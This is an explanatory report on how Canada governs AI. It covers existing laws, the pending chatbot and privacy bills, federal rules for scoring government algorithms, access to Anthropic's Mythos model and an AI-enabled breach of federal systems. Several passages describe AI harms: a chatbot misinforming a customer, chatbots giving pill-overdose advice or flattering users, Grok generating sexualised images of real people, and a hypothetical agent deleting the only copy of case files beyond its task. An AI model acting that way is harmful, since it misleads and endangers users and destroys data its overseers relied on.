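Nobody enforces the code. It has no inspectors or penalties, and signatories don't have to report publicly, so a customer can't tell how long a signatory tested its model. The code can still help a smaller company that wants to behave well and needs a list of what to do. A court might also treat it as evidence of what a careful developer does, but that would only help after someone had suffered harm and sued.

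### The older laws

The oldest rules have already worked in some ordinary cases. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about $800. The tribunal didn't need an AI law, because a business is responsible for what it tells its customers on a web page or through a chatbot.

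Other general laws apply in the same way:

- The Competition Act prohibits false or misleading marketing, including claims about what an AI product can do.
- The Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits discrimination by banks, airlines and other federally regulated employers and services, even if software made the decision. Provincial codes cover most other employers.
- The Criminal Code covers fraud, threats and breaking into computers, whatever tools the offender used.
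- The federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), generally requires consent and an appropriate purpose for using personal data.

These laws mostly depend on somebody noticing the harm and complaining. The Air Canada customer could complain because he knew what the chatbot had told him, but a job applicant whom a program ranked last probably doesn't know that the program exists.

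#### What the Privacy Commissioner could do about Clearview

Clearview AI, an American company, shows the limits of federal privacy enforcement. It copied more than three billion photos from the internet so that police could identify a face by uploading a picture. In February 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and his counterparts in Québec, Alberta and British Columbia found that it had collected Canadians' images without consent and for an inappropriate purpose. Clearview stopped serving Canadian customers during the investigation, but it rejected the findings and wouldn't agree to delete the images.

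The federal commissioner had no power to order Clearview to comply, but the three provincial commissioners did, and they issued orders in December 2021. Clearview went to court, and the Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld that province's order in December 2024, nearly four years after the findings. The investigation ended Clearview's Canadian business fairly quickly, but the dispute over the data it already held lasted for years.

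In January 2026 the current commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, widened an investigation of the social media platform X after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. He has authority over such images because they involve personal data, but he would have none over a chatbot that gave dangerous advice without using anyone's personal data.

### What Tumbler Ridge changed

The Tumbler Ridge shooting exposed another gap. No Canadian law clearly required OpenAI to tell the police about the account it had banned in June 2025, eight months before the attack. PIPEDA allows a company to disclose personal information in some emergencies and investigations but does not require it to do so.

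In March 2026, the month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the government reconvened its expert group on online safety to advise on new issues, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. The government introduced the bill on 10 June. Marc Miller, the culture minister responsible for the bill, cited the shooting when he defended it before a Commons committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

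The shooting was probably not the only reason the bill covers chatbots. Doctors and families had their own. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a paediatrician at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, told the committee that chatbots had given detailed advice on swallowing large numbers of pills, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). But two of the bill's provisions fit the OpenAI case closely:

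- If a user expresses an intention to do something that could cause death or serious injury, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human being.
- The company must publish its criteria for notifying the police about such risks, and how often it has done so.

A company could apparently meet the second requirement by stating that it has no criteria or processes, since Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a law firm's summary, says companies would report these "if any". If the bill had been law in 2025, OpenAI would have had to interrupt the conversations and publish its policy, but its reviewers could still have decided against calling the police. The government and the public could at least have objected to the published policy before the shooting.

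Requiring reports to the police carries risks. Suppose a million Canadians use a chatbot and its filter wrongly flags one in a thousand of them each year. The police would get 1,000 false reports a year, many about people who were writing fiction or were in distress and needed a doctor. Some people would stop confiding in the chatbot, including some it might have directed to help. A duty limited to specific and credible threats, after a human review, would produce fewer false reports, but it would still depend on the judgement of staff like those who reviewed the OpenAI account.

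### How the chatbot bill would work

Bill C-34 would enact a Digital Safety Act for social media, chatbots and some other online services. To count as a chatbot service, an AI system must be open to the public online, hold human-like conversations, be able to simulate a lasting relationship, and give answers that its developer hasn't fully written in advance. The Act's duties would apply only to services with more users than a threshold set by regulation, or to services that cabinet designates.

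Besides the emergency measures, companies would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates any of seven kinds of harmful content, including incitement to violence, terrorist material and content that induces a child to self-harm. They would also have to reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, encourages suicide, or uses manipulation to build an emotional attachment that could cut users off from other people or reality. Each company would publish a digital safety plan with its risk assessments, its safeguards and evidence of how well they work. The new regulator could also give approved researchers access to companies' data, which could help academics who now depend on what developers choose to share.

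In rdnewsnow's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, an advocacy group, called the bill a good first step whose value depends on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, wanted it to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. His request is reasonable because a chatbot can reinforce a dangerous belief just by agreeing with it, without using any tactic a regulator would recognise as manipulation.

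Many of those details would come later, in regulations, as with AIDA. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) counts dozens of important questions that the bill leaves open. Geist reports that one MP defended this by saying that answering them all would take a 1,500-page bill, which Geist found implausible. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the committee that the definitions of harmful content are too vague, and that companies afraid of fines may suppress lawful speech (CityNews, *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, 'shadow banning'*, 2026). Its testimony was mostly about social media, but a chatbot might similarly refuse to discuss a war or an extremist movement with a student.

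The government can justify vagueness in this bill more easily than it could in AIDA, because this bill identifies the kinds of service, the seven kinds of content and the main forms of bad behaviour by chatbots. A company can therefore at least tell what it is supposed to prevent.

### The privacy bill, and a regulator for both

Solomon introduced Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, five days after C-34. C-36 would replace the privacy part of PIPEDA, recognise privacy as a fundamental right, treat children's data as sensitive and let people ask companies to delete their information.

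Its main AI rule would require a company to publish a general account of any automated system that could significantly affect people, and to explain a particular prediction, recommendation or decision to the person concerned on request, according to Legal 500's *Privacy Reform Hits The M&A Deal Table* (2026). The job applicant in the earlier example could then find out that a program had ranked her and ask why, if the federal law covers the employer. Québec already gives people a similar right when a decision is fully automated.

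| | Bill C-34 (online safety) | Bill C-36 (privacy) |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Marc Miller, culture | Evan Solomon, AI |
| What it covers in AI | Public chatbots, AI-generated content on social media | Personal data, automated decisions about people |
| Maximum administrative penalty | $10 million or 3% of global revenue | $10 million or 3% of global revenue |
| Maximum fine for the worst offences | $20 million or 5% of global revenue | $25 million or 5% of global revenue |
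| Latest known stage | Commons heritage committee, early December 2026 | Second reading in the Commons, mid-November 2026 |

The greater amount applies in each case. The 3% exceeds $10 million once a company's revenue passes about $333 million. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum administrative penalty would be $600 million.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings on C-34, starting in mid-November. Miller said on 1 December that he was open to reasonable amendments, according to Head Topics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns*. After the committee finishes, C-34 has to pass the Commons and then the Senate. C-36 is further behind and had not reached a committee by 16 November, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-36 And The Workplace* (2026). Geist estimates that the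 new privacy law would not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

#### Who would enforce them

The Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would enforce both laws. C-34 sets it up as the online safety regulator, and C-36 would make it responsible for privacy in business and give it the longer name. The commission could investigate companies, order them to change what they do and impose penalties, and the Federal Court could enforce its orders. With the power to make such orders, the federal commissioner could have required Clearview to delete its images.

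Budget 2026 proposes $29.3 million a year for the commission after its first five years. The $176.3 million for those first five years is a net figure. *Online safety regulator will cost $176 million over five years* (The Wire Report, 2026) puts the total cost at over $200 million, less $29 million that the government expects to recover in 2030–31, presumably from the companies the commission regulates. Setting up the commission could take up to 18 months, according to *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator* (Nichols, 2026).

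The Privacy Commissioner would lose authority over businesses and oversee only how the federal government handles data. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*, a campaign by a digital rights group, objects that the new regulator would be appointed by cabinet and report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment. Mondaq's *Federal Bill Aimed At Strengthening Privacy Rights Of Canadians* explains that the commission would also have to consider economic growth, along with the law's purpose, the public interest and the best interests of children.

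This is a milder version of the old objection to AIDA, because the commission would be a separate body, which AIDA's commissioner was not. But the Privacy Commissioner doesn't report to any minister, so the change would make privacy regulation less independent. The new regulator would have more power, but the government has not explained convincingly why it couldn't preserve that independence by giving the existing commissioner the power to issue orders and penalties. Having one regulator for both subjects would help with chatbots, since a chatbot that manipulates a lonely teenager is usually also collecting her private information.

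### A mark for trustworthy AI

AI for All promises a certification mark, to be called the Canada Trusted AI Certification. Blakes found it unclear whether the government had prepared any legislation for the certification. The Standards Council received $8.6 million for AI standards under the second phase of the research strategy, and the government has promised to renew the council's AI programme.

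Certification usually involves several organisations. Experts first agree on a standard. The Standards Council then checks that an auditing firm is competent to apply it, which is called accreditation. The firm examines a company or product, and a company that passes can advertise the result.

A certificate's value depends on what the auditor examines. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI, for example whether it assesses risks and makes somebody responsible for them. An organisation can do all this properly and still release a model with a serious flaw. Testing the product itself is more informative, but the results go out of date whenever the developer updates the model, which may be every few weeks. The government doesn't appear to have announced which kind of assessment the Canadian mark will use.

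The mark will probably be most useful for products such as hiring software or medical note-taking tools, whose buyers care about reliability but can't test it themselves. It is unlikely to keep a dangerous model off the market, because a developer that expects to fail doesn't have to apply. Public buyers could make the mark matter more by requiring it in their contracts.

### If a dangerous model came out tomorrow

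Suppose a Toronto company finishes a general-purpose model, and its own tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in hospital software and write programs to exploit them. The company releases it anyway as a public chatbot, a paid service for programmers and a free download. Three weeks later, a criminal uses a downloaded copy to shut down a hospital's computers.

| Rule | What it would mean for the company | Who could act |
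|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | A promise to assess misuse, if the company had signed | Nobody |
| PIPEDA | Nothing about cyberattacks, though it covers personal data used in training | Privacy Commissioner |
| Criminal Code | The attacker is guilty; the company probably isn't | Police and prosecutors |
| Negligence | Possible damages, after years in court | The hospital and its patients |
| Competition Act | A penalty if it had advertised the model as safe | Competition Bureau |
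| Bill C-34, if passed | Duties for the chatbot, probably not for the download or the paid service | The new commission |
| Bill C-36, if passed | New duties on personal data, none on cyberattacks | The new commission |

Criminal law comes closest to covering the release itself. Distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for breaking into computers is an offence, but only if the distributor knows that someone has used it or intends to use it for that purpose. A general-purpose model also writes letters and fixes harmless code, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that hacking was its primary purpose. Criminal negligence requires a death or an injury, and a very serious departure from reasonable conduct.

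Parliament recently passed the Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act, which puts duties on operators of vital systems in federally regulated sectors such as banking, telecommunications and energy, but not on developers of AI models that attackers use against those systems. The Act would generally not cover hospitals either.

Bill C-34 would cover less of this case than its chatbot rules suggest. Malicious software isn't among its seven kinds of harmful content. The emergency duty would have applied if the criminal had told the chatbot that he wanted to kill patients, but he used a downloaded copy. Cabinet could extend the rules by regulation to other harmful chatbot behaviour, which might include helping with cyberattacks. But that would be a stretch for a law about online content, and it still wouldn't cover the downloaded copy.

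So for three weeks no official would have had clear authority to order the company to hand over its test results, warn hospitals or withdraw the model. Solomon or CAISI could only have asked for information. The Cyber Centre could have warned hospitals if someone had told it what the model could do.

The amended version of AIDA might have done better because it included duties for general-purpose models and a rule on reporting serious harm. Even then, a stop order would have protected the hospital only if it had come before the release.

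### Should Parliament pass a frontier AI law?

The example suggests a fairly small law that would apply only to developers of frontier models. They would have to test for a few severe dangers, show the results to a public body before release, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents quickly. The law would also protect staff from dismissal if they reported a hidden danger. A law for perhaps a dozen companies would need fewer regulations than AIDA, which needed so many largely because it covered everything from hiring software to medical tools.

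Its supporters can also point to CAISI's slow negotiations with OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge, since officials are unlikely to learn more from a company before a disaster than they did after one. The existing laws also rely on complaints and lawsuits, which are much better suited to a wrong answer about an airfare than to an attack on many hospitals at once.

One argument against a general AI law is that Canada is a small market, so developers might release models there later or not at all, leaving Canadian firms without tools their competitors have. Models that can be downloaded would still reach Canada. Another argument is that the law could apply most heavily to Cohere, the developer most clearly within its reach, even though Cohere's models are aimed at businesses and may be less dangerous than those of its larger American rivals.

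Parliament would also have to define a frontier model. A definition based on the computing power used in training is easy to apply, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing power. Defining frontier models by their dangerous abilities fits the purpose better, but nobody knows whether a model has those abilities until someone tests it. A regulator would need people who can judge those tests, and the new commission will be busy with social media, privacy and an age limit for teenagers' accounts. If the regulator approved a model it didn't understand, people might trust that model more than they should.

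These difficulties are a strong argument against requiring a licence before each new model is released, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to share test results and report incidents. The large developers already run such tests, so sharing the results would take little extra work and is unlikely to drive them out of Canada. The government would learn about dangers earlier and have much better evidence for deciding whether it needs stronger powers. Canada could also accept reports that developers had already written for other governments, which would address much of the complaint about duplication.

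Such a law would probably need its own bill. C-34 and C-36 are about other things, and a Commons committee can't normally add provisions beyond the scope of the bill it is studying.

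## How does the government check the AI systems it uses itself?

The federal government has stricter rules for its own AI than for any company's. Since April 2020, departments have had to score the risks of a new system before it helps decide who gets a benefit, a permit or a job. They must also publish the result. But the rules don't cover the tax agency, national security systems or most everyday uses of chatbots. Departments also score their own systems, and there is too little public evidence to show how many comply.

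### Which decisions the rules cover

The main rule is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board launched in 2019 and last amended in June 2025. It applies to about 97 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers administrative decisions, those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as admitting a traveller to Canada, authorising a drug, appointing a public servant or opening an investigation into a person's conduct.

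The directive applies even when a system only gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation about a client and the officer makes the final decision. It also covers systems that use ordinary programmed rules instead of AI, if those rules replace or assist human judgment.

The main exemptions are:

- the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the law that created it;
- the Canadian Armed Forces, although the Department of National Defence has to comply;
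- national security systems, for which the secretariat asks departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can;
- systems from before April 2020, unless the department has changed them significantly;
- research and tests that don't affect real clients (a pilot that does affect them counts as real use).

A department can also ask a government-wide review board for an exception to a particular requirement.

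The tax agency's exemption is probably the most important of these gaps, because the agency deals with nearly every adult in the country and is automating part of its risk scoring. It can follow the directive voluntarily, but the Treasury Board can't require it to.

The directive also doesn't apply to systems that only automate calculations or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. That is reasonable for a minimum age, but calculations can do great harm. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, the government automatically compared people's benefits with their average income over a year and demanded repayment from more than 400,000 of them, many of whom owed nothing. No law allowed it to use averages this way, so a similar Canadian system would probably fall under the directive, but someone in the department would first have to notice that the calculation wasn't as straightforward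 as it looked.

### How the answers become a score

For each system that the directive covers, the department completes an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, once at the start of the design and again before the system goes into use. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it, worth up to 77. Most of the risk points are for the data that the system uses (55) and its possible effects on people and the environment (52), while the type of decision is worth only 8.

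The risk score as a share of 169 determines the impact level:

- Level I, little or no impact: up to 25%
- Level II, moderate: 26% to 50%
- Level III, high: 51% to 75%
- Level IV, very high: 76% or more

Mitigation changes the score only if the department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points. It then takes 15% off the risk score. Suppose a system that sorts applications for a disability benefit has 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, which is Level III. If the department gets 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it passes the 80% mark, and the calculation is:

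95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75 ÷ 169 = 48%

The system is now at Level II. With 61 mitigation points it would have stayed at Level III, where a human has to make the final decision. A single point, for example for better consultation, can therefore determine whether the system may refuse somebody a benefit on its own.

The deduction gives departments a reason to consult people and keep good records, but it is too generous at the top of the scale. A system with 149 risk points, 88% of the maximum, can drop to just under 75% and avoid the strictest level. Departments can also earn the mitigation points without addressing the system's worst risk.

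Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This makes sense for mitigation questions, because a department shouldn't get credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It is backwards for risk questions, because a department that doesn't know whether its system could discriminate gets a lower risk score than one that has checked and found a problem. Giving unknown risks the highest score would be safer and would encourage departments to find out.

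### What each level requires

At every level, the department has to consult its lawyers, test the system and monitor its results, tell people how to challenge a decision, and publish the assessment in English and French. Other duties depend on the score. The table below follows the draft amendments in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The adopted version is numbered differently in places, so some details may have changed.

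| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | In plain language | In plain language | Also directs clients to a published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | How the system works in general | Also the reasons for a refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
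| Human involvement | Staff can override the system | Staff can override the system | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior official responsible for a programme, and the deputy head is the department's top official. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* had the same rule on final human decisions. It let departments publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts, an option the draft removed. It also did not require notice or special approval at Level I.

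Peer review is the main outside check. The reviewer can be a professor, a researcher at a non-governmental organisation, an expert from another government body or a paid contractor, and the department must publish the review or a summary before it uses the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out a process meant to make these reviews more consistent. Under the 2024 draft, reviewers would examine the impact assessment as well as the system, which would help them catch a score that is too low. But the department still chooses its own reviewer, and a system wrongly scored at Level I gets no peer review.

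When a person makes the final decision, its quality depends on how much time they have. An officer who handles 150 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has three minutes for each, and will probably accept nearly all of them. The draft would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overruled the system. If officers accept 10,000 recommendations in a row, either the system is excellent or the officers aren't really checking it, and the department should find out which.

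The draft made some rules stricter, but it also dropped a requirement to release source code that the government owns, with exceptions for secrets, and another to plan for the system being unavailable. Without the code, outside researchers have to rely much more on the department's own description of the system.

### A published example

One of the published assessments is for a machine learning system that apparently sorts Employment Insurance files, so that staff can deal with active claims first. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives these scores:

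| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw risk score | 30 |
| Mitigation score | 29 |
| Final risk score | 30 |
| Impact level | I |

The raw and final scores are both 30, so the department did not reach the 80% needed for the 15% deduction. The deduction would have lowered the score to 25.5 points without changing the level. The assessment used an older questionnaire, so its score can't be compared with today's maximum of 169. It was rated Level I, which covers scores up to about a quarter of the maximum, so the maximum at the time must have been at least about 120.

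Because the system was Level I, the department did not have to arrange a peer review, notify clients or analyse how the system might affect different groups of people. The version of the directive in force at the time also allowed Level I systems to make decisions without direct human involvement.

Level I may well be right for a system that mostly changes the order of the work, but that order can matter a lot to somebody who is short of money and whose claim needs correcting. One safeguard in the assessment is that officers recalculate a file if the client asks about it. Clients are less likely to ask if they don't know that a program may have put their file aside, and the rules didn't require anyone to tell them. The 2024 draft would fix this by requiring a plain-language notice even at Level I.

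### Do departments comply?

The government opened a public register of its AI systems in November 2025, with more than 400 entries. Departments have published far fewer impact assessments, numbering in the tens. By spring 2024, Joanna Redden, a professor at Western University, had already found nearly 300 federal uses of AI through news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests, but departments had published fewer than 20 assessments.

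This doesn't show that hundreds of systems broke the rules, because not every registered system needs an assessment. A program that counts whales in satellite images, for example, makes no decision about anybody's rights, and departments are still developing some of the other systems. Suppose departments had published 40 assessments. If 60 of the registered systems needed one, two thirds of those would comply, but if 200 did, only a fifth would. The government could show how many comply by marking which systems fall under the directive and linking each of them to its assessment. No public audit appears to have done this across the whole government.

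The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed closer checks and sought feedback on them. Under the draft amendments, a senior official would approve a summary of how a system met the directive's requirements and send it to the secretariat before the system went into use. The secretariat would also publish a yearly summary of what departments reported. The secretariat's current guidance refers to a second reporting requirement that wasn't in the 2023 directive, so it probably adopted at least part of this plan.

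The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, studied how the assessment had developed and reported that the secretariat's own team called it a work in progress. The team has kept adding questions, which is to its credit, but frequent changes make it hard to compare scores from different years or to tell whether federal AI is becoming riskier.

#### What happens to a department that doesn't

Under the 2023 version, the Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. The Board's general compliance framework includes consequences for institutions, such as extra reporting, and for employees, up to dismissal in serious cases. The 2024 draft left out the section on consequences, but the general framework still covers Treasury Board rules. No department appears to have received a public penalty for missing an assessment.

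Public servants have to follow the directive because their employer requires it, but it doesn't give other people rights the way a law can. Mabkhout, in the law journal *Lex Electronica*, uses it as an example of government instruments that guide officials but aren't truly legally binding. If a department refuses someone a benefit after using a system it never assessed, that person can ask a court to review the decision as unfair or unreasonable. The missing assessment may help their case, but it probably won't be enough to win it. They also have to find out that the department used a system, which is hardest when it has ignored the rules on notice and publication too.

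Putting the main duties into a statute would give people firmer rights. It would also make the rules slower to change, whereas the Treasury Board can now amend them without Parliament and has done so three times since 2019. Parliament could instead legislate only the basic rights to notice, an explanation and an appeal, and leave the questionnaire to the secretariat.

### Translation, chatbots and agents

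Whether the directive covers a generative AI tool depends on what staff use it for. A public servant can ask a chatbot to summarise a news article for colleagues without an assessment, but the department needs one if an officer uses the same chatbot to summarise an applicant's file before deciding on a benefit. The directive also covers chatbots that recommend a course of action to an officer, but not those that direct the public to the right web page.

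The translation tool GCtranslate shows how easily a system can cross this line. Translating an internal memo affects nobody's rights, but an immigration officer might use the tool to read a letter supporting an application. If it turned "was never arrested" into "was arrested", the applicant could be refused. The tool has translated 400 million words so far, or about 20 million sentences at 20 words each. If it reversed the meaning of one sentence in 10,000, that would be 2,000 mistakes. Most would be harmless or easy to spot, but the departments have to know which ones might end up in somebody's file.

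Public servants have guidance for AI uses that the directive doesn't cover. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published a guide to generative AI in September 2023 and revised it in February 2024, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Under the guide, staff's use of these tools should be fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant, or "FASTER". A shorter guide with dos and don'ts for daily work followed in October 2024. General rules on privacy, security and records also apply.

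This approach suits AI agents less well than a chatbot that drafts memos, because an employee can read a memo before sending it, but an agent can act before anyone checks its work. Suppose an agent tidying up a department's servers deletes the only copy of some case files. The directive wouldn't have required an impact assessment, a peer review or human approval of the deletion, because the agent made no administrative decision. The department's security rules might have prevented the deletion, but they mostly cover who has access to what, and the agent was allowed to access the servers.

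Before the 2025 amendments, AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada) asked for much stricter oversight of advanced systems. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) compared the safeguards AIGS Canada wanted, including continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, with those in nuclear power and aviation. In a safety case, the people responsible for a system have to argue, with evidence, that it is safe enough for a particular use. The questionnaire instead adds up points for known kinds of risk, so it can miss a danger that nobody thought to ask about.

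A full safety case would be excessive for a tool that sorts forms, but well worth doing for an agent that can change tax records, move money or control a network. The government could add a simple test based on what a system can do, so that an agent that could cause serious damage needs a review even if it makes no decisions about clients.

### The push to use more AI

In March 2025, the government published its first AI strategy for the federal public service, covering the years up to 2027. Its aims are better services, protection for people and national interests, a more efficient workplace and faster scientific discovery. The government also planned a centre of expertise, training, and more openness about where departments use AI, which led to the register. The strategy promoted both adoption and responsible use, and the secretariat that wrote it also oversees the directive.

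Budget 2026 gives much more money and authority to AI adoption. Digital Transformation Canada will combine Shared Services Canada, which runs the government's networks and data centres, with the Canadian Digital Service, which helps departments build online services. The government has announced a $1 billion fund for it over five years. Its job includes leading AI adoption across the public sector, according to Biometric Update. The government also plans a Digital Transformation Canada Act on how it delivers, governs and manages digital services.

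One central organisation could make federal AI safer. Departments now often buy or build similar tools separately, and a small department may have nobody who can test them. A central organisation could test a tool thoroughly once, negotiate better terms with the supplier and fix a fault everywhere at once. But if forty departments used the same tool, a flaw in it could affect most of the country, rather than one department's clients, before anyone connected the complaints.

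### Who reviews the tools?

Under the current rules, a senior official in the department that uses an AI system is responsible for its assessment, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance. Digital Transformation Canada therefore would not judge its own tools. Giving an existing system to another department for a different service counts as a significant change, so the second department can't just rely on the first one's assessment.

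The separation is sensible in principle but weaker in practice. The department wants the tool because it has fewer staff than before and needs to save money. The secretariat is eliminating about 13% of its positions, and its AI team has to both advise departments on their assessments and make sure they complete them. Digital Transformation Canada will have a fund to spend and projects to finish. If a disagreement over safety delays one of those projects, Digital Transformation Canada will probably have the most resources of the three.

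The merger could also give some peer reviewers a conflict of interest. The 2024 draft added Shared Services Canada to the federal bodies whose experts may peer review Level IV systems, the government's riskiest. If the secretariat adopted that change, some of these reviewers could soon work for the organisation responsible for spreading AI. The secretariat could avoid the conflict by excluding them from reviews of any tool their employer supplies or pays for.

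At the budget press conference, transformation minister Joël Lightbound stressed both savings and Canadian control over the technology. Control helps if a foreign supplier cuts off a service or changes its terms, but a tool run entirely in Canada can still give an officer the wrong summary. The government doesn't appear to have said whether the planned Act will leave oversight with the secretariat, or whether anyone will have the power to stop a project that fails its tests.

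CAISI would be an obvious choice to test the tools that many departments share. The government has discussed having Cohere's products tested. Unlike with most commercial models, the government is the customer here, so it can make access for testers a condition of the contract. Under the directive, departments are already expected to keep the right to test proprietary systems for audits and investigations. One percent of the transformation fund would provide $2 million a year for such tests, enough for about ten specialists at $200,000 each.

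## What can Canada do about frontier models built abroad?

Canada can ask foreign AI developers for access to their models and urge other governments to test them jointly, but no Canadian law requires developers to cooperate. In June 2026, Canada's cyber security agency gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had withheld from the public. The United States then temporarily banned foreign access, and it is unclear whether Canada can use the model again. The Canadian government's main proposal, an international board that would test models before release, doesn't exist yet.

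### Heavy use, little leverage

Foreign companies develop almost all the frontier models that Canadians use. Cohere, which ISED counts among the world's handful of frontier model companies, is the exception, but it sells only to businesses and governments.

Canada ranks second to the United States in use of Claude relative to working-age population, according to Anthropic figures reported by BetaKit, but it accounts for only 2.6% of Claude's total use. If Canada threatened to restrict Claude, Anthropic would be risking that small share, while Canadian firms and researchers might lose a tool they rely on every day.

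The United States has much more influence over these companies, even without a law. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House met on 3 December with six companies that had signed its AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Canadians would benefit if the auditors caught a dangerous fault, but the White House's account includes no role for foreign governments. Canada could ask the companies to share the auditors' findings, which would take little effort.

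### Access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected organisations access to the model Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. According to Mondaq's *Project Glasswing*, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws within weeks. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had checked five million times.

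Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, all chosen by the company (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). On 2 June, Anthropic added 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Solomon confirmed that Canada was one of the new participants, with access to the Mythos model through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. He would not identify the Canadian companies that also had access (Global News, 2026, *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says*).

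The United States later banned foreign access to the model and then lifted the restrictions, though BetaKit doesn't date either event. When BetaKit asked whether the Cyber Centre had its access back, a spokesperson for its parent agency, the Communications Security Establishment, said Canada was still a participant in Glasswing and referred further questions to Anthropic. That leaves it unclear whether the centre has access, because an organisation can belong to a programme without being able to use the model.

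The government also hasn't disclosed which federal systems the Cyber Centre examined with Mythos, how many flaws it found or how many it fixed. Secrecy makes sense for flaws that are still open, but less sense for a yearly count of those already fixed, which would let Parliament judge how useful the access was.

Jon Ferguson of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority, which manages the .ca domain, thought Mythos might be more clever marketing than a technological revolution. But he told BetaKit that it still showed how vulnerable Canada was without its own AI capacity. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* had pointed out in June that Canada's access depended on the will of an American company. The ban showed that access also depended on the American government, which a better contract with Anthropic wouldn't have changed.

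Canadians would keep some protection under a ban of this kind, because when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw that Mythos found, Canadian users get the update too. The ban would mainly affect software that only Canada uses, such as a department's own permit or benefits system, because nobody in the United States has a reason to scan it. Switching to another supplier would help if Anthropic withdrew the model, but it would help less if Washington blocked access, since most of the likely alternatives are American too. Canada would need an assurance from the American government that cyber defence agencies in allied countries will keep their access, or at least get notice before losing it.

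Glasswing also gave Canada no say over Mythos. Participants used the model to examine their own software, not to test the model's safety, which would have meant trying to get around its safeguards and checking whether it behaved deceptively. Anthropic, not any government, decided that Mythos was too dangerous to release. Solomon called that decision "the responsible path", but he had no power to require it.

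### The attack on federal systems

On 30 November 2026 the government disclosed that it had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) said the activity "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools", and that organisations elsewhere in Canada and abroad had detected similar incidents.

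The government has described only one breach in any detail, at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. It affected New Export Controls Online (NEXCOL), the website where exporters apply for permits to sell controlled goods abroad. The ministry learned of the breach on 25 November, took the system offline, and restored it on 28 November (Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026)). On 1 December the minister, Anita Anand, said the breach had affected about 125,000 documents and 4,600 people and organisations (The Canadian Press' *Export data breach affected 4,600 people, organizations and 125,000 documents* (2026)).

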